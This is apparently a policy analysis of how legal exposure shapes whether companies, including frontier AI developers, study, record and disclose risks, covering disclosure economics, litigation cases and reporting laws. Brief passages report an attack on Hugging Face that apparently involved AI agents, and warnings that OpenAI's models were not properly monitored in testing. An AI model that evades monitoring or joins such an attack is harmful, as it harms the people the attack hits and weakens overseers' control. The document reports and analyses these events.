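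Let π(h) be a company's profit, before the cost of a study, when buyers expect harm h. Under mandatory disclosure, a study is worth E[π(h)] − π(E[h]), the average profit when buyers know the harm minus the profit when they expect the average harm. This difference is positive because an informed company can adjust its price, so some companies run studies even when they must publish the results. In the $5 example, however, both terms equal $90, so the study is worth nothing.

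Under voluntary disclosure, a company reveals a study's result only if the harm is lower than buyers expect from a company that stays silent. The study's value to the company is therefore the extra profit from announcing good results, averaged over all possible results, with bad results counted as zero. Polinsky and Shavell prove that this value is always higher than under mandatory disclosure, so companies learn more when they are free to withhold results.

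Mandatory disclosure can still be the better rule. In one of their numerical examples, 90% of consumers value a product at 5 and the rest at 7, and its harm is either 4 or 6. Studying the harm costs half the companies 0.2 and the other half 1. If there is an 80% chance that the harm is 4, the same companies study under both rules. Social welfare (the value of the product to consumers minus all costs and harm) is then 0.79 under mandatory disclosure instead of 0.70, because buyers also learn when a company finds that the harm is 6.

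If the chance of the lower harm is only 25%, a study is worth 0.175 under mandatory disclosure, so no company pays the 0.2 it costs. Under voluntary disclosure a study is worth 0.218, so half the companies pay for one, and welfare rises from 0.15 to 0.163. The entire gain comes from consumers who would have avoided the product but learn that it is safe enough to buy. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple test for when each rule is better.

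They reach the same conclusions if companies are liable for negligence in making the product, because companies then take proper care and never have to pay. Under strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm however careful it was, the two disclosure rules have the same effect. Buyers know they will be compensated, so the danger doesn't affect what they will pay, and the company gains nothing by hiding it.

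### When knowledge increases liability

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, models how accident liability affects the decision to investigate a risk. Someone whose activity may be dangerous can pay to find out whether it is before choosing how much to spend on precautions. Shavell assumes that this person cares only about average costs and has no insurance, and that courts make no mistakes. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, restate his results and add insurance to the model.

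Under strict liability, people study a risk exactly when doing so is worthwhile for society. They bear the full cost of any accident, so a study saves them as much as it saves society.

Under negligence law, how much people study risks depends on what courts expect them to have known. People study the right amount if courts either treat failing to make a worthwhile study as negligent in itself or demand the precautions that someone who had made every worthwhile study would take. But if courts demand only the precautions that suit what a person actually knew, people can save money by not studying the risks.

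Suppose courts expect a company to spend $10 on precautions if it hasn't studied a danger. If it has, they expect it to spend $2 when the danger is small and $50 when it is large. With a 25% chance that the danger is large, a company that does the study spends $14 on average. That is $4 more than it would spend without the study, so it would refuse the study even if it were free.

In American law, securities fraud depends largely on what a company actually knew, while California's product liability cases also cover dangers the company could have known about. Under the California rule, a company has less to gain from not looking for those dangers.

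To add liability to the example of the $5 study, suppose a company that knowingly sells a dangerous product expects to pay bystanders $40 in damages, while one that doesn't know of the danger pays nothing. Buyers don't receive this money, so prices stay the same.

| Disclosure rule | What buyers infer from silence | Liability for known danger | Yield from studying | Yield from not studying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
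| Mandatory | Ignorance | None | $85 | **$90** |
| Voluntary | Ignorance | None | **$92.50** | $90 |
| Voluntary | Danger | None | **$85** | $60 |
| Mandatory | Ignorance | $40 | $75 | **$90** |
| Voluntary | Ignorance | $40 | $82.50 | **$90** |
| Voluntary | Danger | $40 | **$75** | $60 |

Under mandatory disclosure, the advantage of ignorance grows from $5 to $15. Under voluntary disclosure, the outcome now depends on what buyers expect. If buyers think no company studies its product, they pay $90 for a product whose maker discloses nothing, and no company chooses to study. If they think every company studies, they pay only $60 for that product, and every company chooses to study. Any liability above $10 makes widespread ignorance stable.

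The company might also be able to fix the problem. Suppose it can remove a danger it has found for $30, then sell the product for $100. Under mandatory disclosure, studying now yields 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 70 − 5 = $87.50. If only companies that knew of the danger have to pay damages, that is still less than the $90 it would make by not studying. If companies that didn't know have to pay too, not studying yields 90 − 0.25 × 40 = $80, so the company studies.

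Insurance can weaken a company's incentive to study its risks. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a cautious company may prefer ignorance even under strict liability, because an insurer will charge it an average premium. If the company studies its product, it may discover that the product is unusually dangerous and have to pay more.

Harsher penalties for hiding forecasts may not increase disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who must pay damages if caught hiding an estimate of an asset's value. When the damages or the chance of being caught increase, the seller discloses less often. This is probably because buyers will pay more for a silent seller's asset if they expect compensation when he is caught hiding an estimate.

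### Do AI developers fit these models?

Developers have reasons to forecast besides reassuring buyers. Corvane needs to know when its next model will be good at hacking, so it can secure the model in time, and when the model will be ready, so it can hire staff and rent computers. If the $5 study also saved $8 in planning costs, it would yield $93 under mandatory disclosure, and Corvane would do the study.

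*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that tests of a company's safeguards can support its case for using a model internally, although it may not want to disclose poor results. Corvane also has its own reason to forecast when its models will gain new capabilities, since it can hardly plan otherwise. But it can run its business without estimating the probability that they will kill a million people, so a duty to disclose is more likely to discourage forecasts of catastrophe than forecasts of capabilities.

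A company also gains less from staying ignorant of a risk if it will find out later anyway. Once Corvane releases a model, outside researchers can test it. If they find a dangerous flaw that Corvane never looked for, Corvane will have to fix it after customers have come to rely on the model. Corvane can go longer without learning about flaws in a model that only its own staff use. California's SB 53 may even encourage it not to look, since a developer that hasn't assessed such a model seems to have nothing to send the state.

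Corvane would struggle to convince anyone that it knew nothing about its product's risks, because its engineers have suspicions before they run a formal test. Polinsky and Shavell note that if companies have private beliefs about their products' risks, buyers will see a decision not to study those risks as a bad sign. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* reaches a related result for sellers of assets. Mandatory disclosure leads to the best possible outcome if buyer and seller start out equally informed, but not if the seller already knows more.

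Many buyers may not notice when a company discloses nothing. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) found, in a model of a monopoly, that disclosure becomes less likely as more consumers are unaware that a product might have harmful effects. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) observes that AI suppliers can also highlight favorable test scores while underreporting safety risks. If buyers in the $5 example never become suspicious, they keep paying $90 for a silent company's product. Companies then study their products, and those that find a danger hide it and keep the extra $30. Mandatory disclosure would lead to fewer studies, but it would also end that profit.

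The economic models fit AI worst in their assumptions about who gets hurt. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, all the victims are buyers, so a product known to be dangerous sells for less. But most people harmed by a cyberattack or an engineered disease would never have bought the AI model that helped cause it, and customers might even pay more for an AI model that is good at finding security flaws. If a product known to be dangerous sold for as much as a safe one, buyers would give the company no reason to hide the danger.

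The company might still fear courts and regulators. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, warns that without legal protection, developers and others may have strong reasons to suppress information about risks. Strict liability would not fully solve this problem for the largest disasters. Bajtelsmit and Thistle assume that whoever causes an accident can pay for it, but a developer worth $1 trillion could not pay for $10 trillion of damage, so it has too little financial reason to learn about a danger that large.

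The risk of speeding up rivals is another reason to keep quiet. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that has verified evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish it. A warning lets others defend themselves, for example by patching software, but a rival may also infer from it that the lab is ahead and speed up. In the model, labs that are further ahead lose more when this happens, so they withhold warnings more often.

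Ding also shows that if a lab gains from warning others only by lowering the risk of an accident that would hurt it too, voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk even when they make the rival speed up. The lab in this model already has its evidence. If a law required labs to publish such evidence, a leading lab might decide not to collect it.

### Do fewer forecasts make people less safe?

In the original $5 example, the company pays for a study that doesn't protect anyone, because the product stays just as dangerous. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes "mere foreknowledge" from information that can raise the value of what is for sale. He concludes that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that sellers should have to disclose what they know. A forecast of catastrophe that nobody acts on is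 also mere foreknowledge, and losing it would not make anyone less safe.

Even when Polinsky and Shavell find that voluntary disclosure is better, the extra studies it encourages help only because companies announce the good results. In their model, companies hide the bad results and can't use them to make their products safer. But people worried about AI catastrophes mainly need to know about the bad results.

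Suppose that when disclosure is voluntary, developers make 12 forecasts and hide the three alarming ones. When disclosure is mandatory, they make only eight and publish them all, including two alarming ones. The public then learns of two dangers instead of none. The duty has probably made people safer if developers would have ignored all three dangers, but it may have left one unfixed if they would have quietly fixed all three.

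A reporting duty might also change how developers behave before they have anything to report. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that having to report the results of safety evaluations could deter developers from sacrificing safety for speed and push less cautious ones to invest more in safety. Polinsky and Shavell's model can't capture this effect. But a developer could avoid reporting by skipping the evaluations, so the effect depends on whether something else, such as the EU's code of practice, makes developers run them.

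A careless forecast can be worse than none. For example, Anthropic overlooked its contractor platforms when it gave its "very low" rating in February 2026, and a company that had made no estimate might have been less confident.

The effect of a missing forecast also depends on what a developer does when it doesn't know whether a model is dangerous. If a company slows a release when it can't rule out a danger, as OpenAI did with Astra, not knowing delays its products. The company then has a reason to study the risk, and it is more careful until it does. A company that releases any model it hasn't shown to be dangerous can release its products sooner by not studying the risk.

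## What is the evidence that legal exposure changes what companies study and write down?

Most internal forecasts that reach a court get there through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents relevant to the dispute. These include drafts, spreadsheets, survey answers and chat messages. If investors sued Corvane over the release it had to shelve, they could demand the memo with the 30% forecast, any earlier draft that put the figure at 60%, and messages from colleagues who disagreed. Their lawyers could also question the memo's author under oath.

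Agencies such as the FTC can subpoena documents before they sue, though a company may hand over very little, as California accuses OpenAI of doing. Employees can also take what they know to a regulator, a journalist or a plaintiff's lawyer.

A company generally doesn't have to put its thoughts in writing. But once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must keep the relevant documents it already has, and a judge can penalize it for destroying them. A company that wants to avoid a damaging document therefore has to keep it from being written in the first place.

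### What can lawyers keep confidential?

Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications in which it sought or received legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege covers what employees tell the company's lawyers, but not the underlying facts. Suppose Corvane's safety lead emails a company lawyer to say there is a 30% chance the safeguards will be late, and asks whether investors need to know. Corvane can withhold the email, but not the memo she had already written for the chief executive. If someone asks her under oath what her team estimated, she has to answer.

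Copying a lawyer on the memo wouldn't change this. Corvane would have a better claim to privilege if its lawyers had commissioned the forecast in order to advise the company. Even then, a court might order Corvane to hand it over if executives had mainly used it to decide when to release the model.

A company also loses the privilege if it used its lawyers' advice to further a crime or fraud (the crime-fraud exception). A lawyer may advise a client on what the law requires it to disclose, but may not help it hide evidence.

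### Four responses to exposure

Corvane could respond to the threat of legal discovery in four ways, which differ in who ends up knowing about the danger. It could decide not to study whether its safeguards will be ready. It could study the question but not quantify the answer, calling a delay "possible" instead of 30% likely. It could let the team discuss the figure but not write it down. Or it could record the forecast but not publish it.

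| Response | Who still knows | What a court could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Not studying | Nobody, though staff may have suspicions | Evidence that the company chose not to look |
| Not quantifying | Staff, roughly | A vague memo, and testimony about what it meant |
| Not writing down | Whoever took part in the discussion | Testimony, if witnesses remember |
| Not publishing | People inside the company | The forecast itself |

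Not studying a risk does the most damage, because the engineers who might have fixed the problem don't learn about it either. If Corvane makes a forecast but doesn't publish it, the forecast can still change what the company builds. Economic models of disclosure mostly cover not studying and not publishing, but much of the evidence from real companies is about numbers and wording.

### Untested chemicals

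The law professor Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argued that American law rewards chemical makers for not testing their products. Someone who thinks a chemical made them ill has to prove that it can cause the illness, which usually takes scientific research. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research, but if it finds harm, it gives victims the evidence they need. Wagner (2004) argued that regulation also discouraged research, because it often didn't require companies to assess their products' harms and imposed extra burdens on those that did.

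The Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* (1997) examined a random sample of chemicals and concluded that the most basic safety facts were unavailable for most of the important chemicals in American commerce. The next year, the Environmental Protection Agency found that only 7% of the chemicals produced in the largest volumes had a full set of basic toxicity data, and that 43% had none.

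It is less clear that fear of lawsuits caused the gap. Tests cost money, and federal law generally let companies sell chemicals without doing them, so a manufacturer with no legal worries might have skipped them too. In 1998 the agency asked companies to supply the missing data, under threat of compulsory tests, and they volunteered to do so for more than 2,000 chemicals. If they had feared what the results would show, they would probably have resisted more.

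### Do juries punish companies for analyzing a risk?

If juries punish companies for weighing lives against money, companies have a reason to avoid putting numbers on a danger. *Corporate Risk Analysis* (Viscusi 2000) tested whether jurors punish companies this way, using almost 500 people eligible for jury service. Each read about a car accident and decided whether to award punitive damages, which punish the company and are added to the victim's compensation. The versions they read differed in whether the manufacturer had analyzed the risk beforehand and in what kind of analysis it had used.

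A sound cost-benefit analysis did not make punitive damages less likely. Participants also imposed larger penalties when the company had followed government practice and placed a higher value on each life. They apparently treated that value as a starting point for the award. A manufacturer that valued a life at $5 million would spend more on safety than one that used $1 million, but could expect a larger penalty if it still decided against a repair.

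According to the working paper's abstract, analysis made punitive awards more frequent, but the abstract of the *Corporate Risk Analysis* article reports only that it did not reduce them. The difference matters for incentives because a company has no legal reason to avoid an analysis that merely fails to help it in court.

Two real verdicts fit the experiment. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors (GM), partly because the company had analyzed the risk of fires and the cost of design changes. Another jury awarded $250 million against Chrysler after six-year-old Sergio Jimenez was thrown from a minivan whose rear door had opened, and died. A stronger latch would have cost 50 cents per vehicle, plus $100,000 for tooling. Viscusi thought jurors in such cases compare the 50 cents with one child's death, rather than the total cost with the total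 number of lives saved.

But neither company paid the full award. The judge cut GM's punitive damages to about $1.1 billion, and an appeals court overturned Chrysler's. Since 2003, the Supreme Court has also discouraged punitive awards of more than nine times the compensatory damages.

In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun considered Viscusi's result unsurprising after the public outrage over the Ford Pinto. Ford was said to have left an $11 safety alteration out of the car because of a cost-benefit analysis. In a follow-up in *Punitive Damages*, Viscusi (2002) again found that mock jurors punished companies for balancing risk against cost, though the size of the award depended on how the analysis was presented. Model jury instructions did not solve the problem because participants were unwilling or unable to follow them.

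Viscusi's participants answered a survey, whereas real jurors hear both sides and deliberate. More importantly, he studied jurors, not companies. His results give companies a reason to fear producing numbers, but they don't show that any company stopped calculating.

An AI developer would face the same problem if it wrote that a release had a 2% chance of causing mass casualties and that delaying it would cost $3 billion. Anthropic rates risk in words, and its prospectus gives no probability of catastrophe, although Amodei has stated one in public. Legal caution could explain this, but so could doubt that anyone can justify a number.

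### General Motors' list of words

In 2008, GM gave employees a presentation on how to write about possible safety problems. It listed 68 words to avoid, including "safety", "chaotic" and "problem", according to the Associated Press' *GM recall investigation reveals banned words*. The presentation warned that "defect" could be "regarded as a legal admission." Engineers were to write "does not perform to design" instead, according to the ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?*

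Some of GM's advice to staff was sensible. CNN Money's *"Deathtrap," "widowmaker," "rolling sarcophagus"* (2014) describes how GM discouraged "This is a lawsuit waiting to happen" and recommended something like a report that the wipers ran for three or four seconds and then quit for seven or eight minutes, which an engineer can use to fix them. But replacing "defect" with a phrase that sounds harmless doesn't help anyone fix a car, and GM also used the slides to tell staff to imagine their words in a major newspaper, according to Fox Business' *GM to engineers*.

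The presentation became public in May 2014, during an investigation of faulty ignition switches in 2.6 million cars. The switches could slip out of position during driving and stop the airbags from inflating in a crash. In a settlement with NHTSA, the federal auto safety regulator, GM admitted that it had broken the law by failing to report the defect and paid a $35 million fine. NHTSA's acting head, David Friedman, said GM "desperately needs to rethink the corporate philosophy" behind the training, according to Safety News Alert. GM replied that it now encouraged employees to discuss safety.

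The presentation is good evidence that legal exposure changed what GM taught its engineers to write, but weaker evidence that the wording delayed the recall. GM had failed to report the defect for more than a decade, so the delay began years before the presentation.

Google, which trains frontier models, deleted many internal chats after 24 hours and taught staff to avoid terms such as "market share," according to a 2024 antitrust ruling by federal judge Amit Mehta. He was "taken aback" by the company's efforts to avoid leaving a paper trail. The case did not involve safety, but employees who have learned to avoid certain terms when writing about competition may do the same when writing about dangerous models.

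### Meta's research on children and teenagers

The evidence about Meta is the most direct. In September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research on children using its virtual reality products. They said lawyers had screened and edited studies. Sattizahn also testified that Meta had told his team to erase evidence that children in Germany had received sexual propositions in virtual reality. Meta called the allegations nonsense and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, since 2022.

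A month later, Judge Yvonne Williams described similar interventions in the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. The District had sued Meta under its consumer protection law, and Meta had handed over four documents and then demanded them back as privileged. Williams wrote that in two of them, researchers relayed lawyers' advice to remove findings about teenagers' developmental vulnerability because government investigators could use those findings. A third document concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health, and the fourth concerned a presentation for executives. The lawyers had told researchers to "remove," "block" and "limit" their work.

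Williams applied the crime-fraud exception because she found probable cause to believe that Meta had used the advice to obscure its liability in related lawsuits. Probable cause is a much lower standard than proof, and she stressed that she had not decided whether Meta committed any misconduct. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed," according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. That doesn't address the studies that lawyers allegedly blocked, which would have produced no findings to delete.

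Other judges may see the advice as ordinary legal work. In January 2026, a federal judge in California refused to apply the crime-fraud exception to Meta documents about its research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). Williams refused the same month to reconsider her order, accusing Meta of "sleight of hand" in recharacterizing the documents (Curley, 2026, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*). In July, the District's highest court declined to intervene, but only because her ruling was not a "clear and indisputable error" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026).

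The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, had supported Meta in that appeal. Its *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* cites a guide for corporate lawyers titled *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. Lawyers routinely advise staff to write carefully, and most of that advice is lawful. Meta's case stands out because researchers recorded the reason for the changes. The disputed judgments about privilege don't alter that record, and Williams noted that Meta had not challenged the record's accuracy.

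### OpenAI's economic research

No current or former employee of a frontier developer appears to have testified publicly that lawyers changed an estimate of catastrophic risk. Meta trains frontier models, but its disputed studies were about teenagers and children rather than catastrophic risk. The best-known complaints about OpenAI concern publication and confidentiality.

When the economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025, he wrote in a farewell message that his team was torn between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm." eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) cites WIRED for this account. WIRED's sources said OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about harms such as job losses. At least one other member of the team left. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research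 That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, the economics team's head reported to Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs.

OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work. It also works with outside economists, some of whom join the team part-time. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the company shouldn't avoid hard subjects, but that as the leading developer of AI it was expected to take responsibility for outcomes. The expansion is compatible with Cunningham's complaint, because OpenAI could do more research while choosing more carefully what to publish.

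Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI until October 2024, complained in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that the company's prominence made it hard to publish on every topic he cared about. But he gave other reasons for leaving, including wanting more independence, and still described OpenAI as an exciting place to work.

Commercial and political interests explain this dispute better than fear of lawsuits does. A worker who loses her job to AI has no obvious legal claim against the company that trained the model, but forecasts of mass unemployment could turn customers and politicians against the company. Cunningham's complaint was about what OpenAI published, and nobody appears to have alleged that OpenAI stopped studying the subject.

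### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In the fall of 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The first reports, on October 1, alleged that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI later said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

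The researchers dispute this. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the three wrote that he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

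Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research. The three researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. If the messages are gone, perhaps neither side can prove what they contained.

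OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing the researchers was secrecy, which is plausible in an industry that guards its research from rivals. Legal exposure may also have been a motive, since METR was investigating an incident over which California later sued. But nobody has produced a document showing that either of these, or the researchers' views on safety, was the main reason. The researchers said they feared the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement inside OpenAI. That fear is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that their former colleagues now write fewer warnings.

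Constantin describes an October 29 letter from 20 House Democrats about warnings inside OpenAI. Citing *The New York Times*, the lawmakers wrote that two employees had told executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter. If the lawmakers are right, OpenAI's staff made an accurate forecast, and executives set it aside for commercial reasons.

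### Developers that publish bad news

Anthropic published its contractor-platform lapse, its staff's disagreement over the word "low", and an AI model's criticism of the company's report, while expecting that its statements about risk "may be used against us in litigation." OpenAI also released damaging information about the Hugging Face attack. On the day of the lawmakers' letter, it said that it had run its new monitors on records of the attack and that they had flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. A plaintiff might cite this as evidence that better monitoring could have stopped the agents, although courts limit the use of later safety improvements to prove negligence.

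These disclosures show that legal exposure doesn't always silence a developer. It can even prompt disclosure, and Section 11 is probably why Anthropic added its acceleration forecast to the prospectus. Companies can also benefit commercially from publishing warnings. After Amodei warned about lost white-collar jobs, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win favorable regulation. Sacks may be wrong about the motive, but a company that markets itself as careful does gain something by sounding worried.

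The bad news that developers publish doesn't show how many risks they decline to study. Legal discovery or a leak may expose a forecast that a developer suppressed, but if nobody made a forecast, there is nothing to find. Evidence that developers avoid studying risks will therefore usually be weaker than evidence of other responses to legal exposure, even if avoidance is common.

### Does the law protect employees who disagree?

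SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting information if they have reasonable cause to believe it reveals a violation of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem.

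METR, Redwood Research and journalists are not on that list, so the three OpenAI researchers would struggle to rely on SB 53 if the company fired them only for what they told outsiders. If they had also reported a danger internally, and that report contributed to their firing, OpenAI would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

The SEC's Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies too. In 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements broke this rule, partly by making staff give up their right to a reward for reporting violations. The SEC does not appear to have announced a case.

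Protection from retaliation is narrower. The Dodd-Frank Act protects employees only if they reported to the SEC before the company retaliated. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects employees who report suspected securities violations internally, but mainly at listed companies, so it now covers Anthropic's staff more clearly than OpenAI's.

None of these laws protects someone merely for disagreeing with a company's risk estimate. Suppose Corvane officially estimates a 1% chance that its next model will help someone cause mass casualties, and one of its safety researchers thinks the chance is 10%. If her estimate is based on general pessimism about AI, a court would probably find the danger too vague. If she has watched the safeguards fail in tests and Corvane plans to release the model anyway, SB 53 probably protects her for reporting the danger, even if she is wrong.

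She might also be protected if she agreed with the 1% estimate. If Corvane told the public that the chance was one in a million, she could report that statement as a possible violation of SB 53. If the statement had misled investors, she could report it to the SEC.

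## Which rules would reward looking for risks?

Employees can report a danger only if they know about it, and a company can try to keep them all from finding out. Four existing rules make this risky for the company, but they differ widely in how much ignorance they allow.

Product liability law tolerates the least ignorance of risks. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a case about a man who died of cancer after working with asbestos insulation for about three decades, a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must know what an expert would know about its product and must test it in proportion to the danger. The third Restatement similarly treats a seller as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed, which lawyers call constructive knowledge.

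If Corvane never studies whether its chatbot makes users dependent, it can't defend itself simply by saying it didn't know. But an injured user would have to prove what such a study would have found. Many courts also don't recognize failure to test as a separate claim, so the failure matters only after a defect or a missing warning has hurt someone.

Wilful blindness is much harder to prove. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court treated the company as if it had known of the patent. The Court's test requires proof that a defendant believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Corvane's chief executive might meet that test if she strongly suspected that a model could help design a pathogen and canceled the evaluation to avoid finding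 out, but she wouldn't if the question had never occurred to her.

The due diligence defense under Section 11 is demanding, but it applies only when a company sells registered securities. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a court rejected the defense for a director who had joined the board about a month before the sale and relied on other people's assurances, and for underwriters whose lawyers had not checked management's answers against the company's records. By that standard, a bank selling Corvane's shares should read the safety team's forecasts and not just ask about concerns. But the bank is responsible for checking the prospectus rather than the model, so it may have done its job if Corvane has made no forecast and the prospectus says so.

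### What directors must ask

Delaware law, which governs Anthropic and many other large companies, also requires directors to oversee the company. In *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware court held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that keeps them informed about whether the company is obeying the law. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf if the directors made no such effort or consciously ignored the system's warnings. The judge wrote that this may be the hardest claim to win in corporate law.

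Two later cases made it somewhat easier for shareholders to sue directors over poor oversight. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. Managers had seen earlier signs of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular schedule for discussing the subject. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue because food safety was "mission critical" to the company. Complying with government inspections didn't excuse the board from monitoring food safety itself. In 2021, a lower Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing, whose board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and had treated the first 737 MAX crash largely as a public relations problem. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to the company.

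An AI developer's board should therefore have a regular way to hear about catastrophic risk and should respond to what it hears. A board that discusses safety every quarter is probably protected even if it receives a badly mistaken estimate, while one that never asks about safety is not. Delaware courts have also hesitated to apply *Caremark* to business risks that involve no violation of law. In 2022, for example, one dismissed a suit over the hacking of the software company SolarWinds. That limit matters less for a developer covered by SB 53, which makes it illegal for the developer to break its own safety framework.

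None of these four rules reliably leads to a forecast that reaches someone who can prevent the harm before anyone is hurt. Five proposals might do better. A good one would make developers more willing to forecast and would get their forecasts to someone who can act on them.

### Requiring a forecast

A legislature could require every developer to answer the same forecasting question in the same way. For example, each could estimate how likely it is to have a model within 12 months that passes a particular biological weapons test. A developer couldn't avoid disclosure by not forecasting, and a regulator could check the answers later. If Corvane gave ten capabilities a 20% chance each and six of them arrived within the year, the regulator would have reason to distrust its next forecasts. Regulators couldn't check forecasts of catastrophes this way, because catastrophes are too rare. The EU's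 code of practice already calls for timelines, but it lets each company define its own tiers and choose its own method.

Companies may comply without thinking about the risks. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that safety problems had persisted despite formal compliance through "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'." A fixed question makes thoughtless compliance harder, because it calls for a specific answer such as "20%", which can turn out to be wrong, rather than a vague statement such as "AI may pose risks". But it also encourages staff to study only what the form covers.

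In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose that the SEC issue guidance on which AI risks are material, require prompt notice of material AI incidents, and add a section on AI governance and risk to annual reports. They examined 7,856 filings about AI that companies made between November 2022 and September 2025 to report significant events, and found that almost all concerned commercial matters, such as partnerships and financial results, rather than risks.

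Under their plan, investors would learn about failures sooner, but Corvane wouldn't have to predict anything, because the plan deliberately focuses on business effects rather than "abstract capabilities." In *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2025), two of them argued that the story of a runaway superintelligence doesn't belong in corporate filings. Anthropic included existential risk in its prospectus a year later. Investors are also poorly placed to prevent a disaster, since they can sell their shares but can't secure a hospital's network. The SEC does not appear to have adopted the plan, and most of its 2026 proposals would reduce disclosure.

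### Confidential reports and who reads them

A developer that reports privately to a regulator avoids the publicity that might discourage it from forecasting. SB 53's confidential summaries already work this way, although a court could still order the developer to hand over its own copy in a lawsuit. Two older reporting systems show what can go wrong.

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires chemical companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) promptly when they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk. It doesn't require them to look for that information. Many companies failed to report even the information they had. In 1991 the EPA offered to cap penalties at $1 million for each company that searched its files and handed over overdue reports. More than 100 companies signed up and submitted over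 10,000 studies and reports.

DuPont still held back information about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon. The EPA alleged that by 1981 the company had evidence that PFOA could pass from a pregnant worker to her fetus. The agency learned of the evidence two decades later, after a lawyer suing DuPont obtained the company's documents. DuPont settled for $16.5 million in 2005 without admitting liability.

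Even reports that arrived on time didn't always help. The Intercept reported in 2021 that the EPA had received at least 1,240 substantial-risk reports since the start of 2019 and had made only one public. Agency scientists said colleagues assessing chemicals often didn't see the reports either. The EPA blamed a lack of resources and resumed publication the next year.

Carmakers face a stricter duty. They must tell NHTSA, the auto safety regulator, about a safety defect within five working days of determining that one exists. A federal court held in 1983 that the duty also applies when a company *should* have determined this, so a company can't avoid it by refusing to reach a conclusion. After a series of fatal tire failures, Congress passed a law in 2000 that led NHTSA to also require regular reports of deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims, so that it could spot defects itself.

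This system also failed at both reporting and follow-up. Honda failed to report 1,729 claims of death or injury between 2003 and 2014 and paid $70 million in penalties. NHTSA had a state trooper's report from 2007 that linked the position of a GM ignition switch to airbags that hadn't opened in a fatal crash. Nobody at the agency acted on the link, and the recall didn't begin until 2014.

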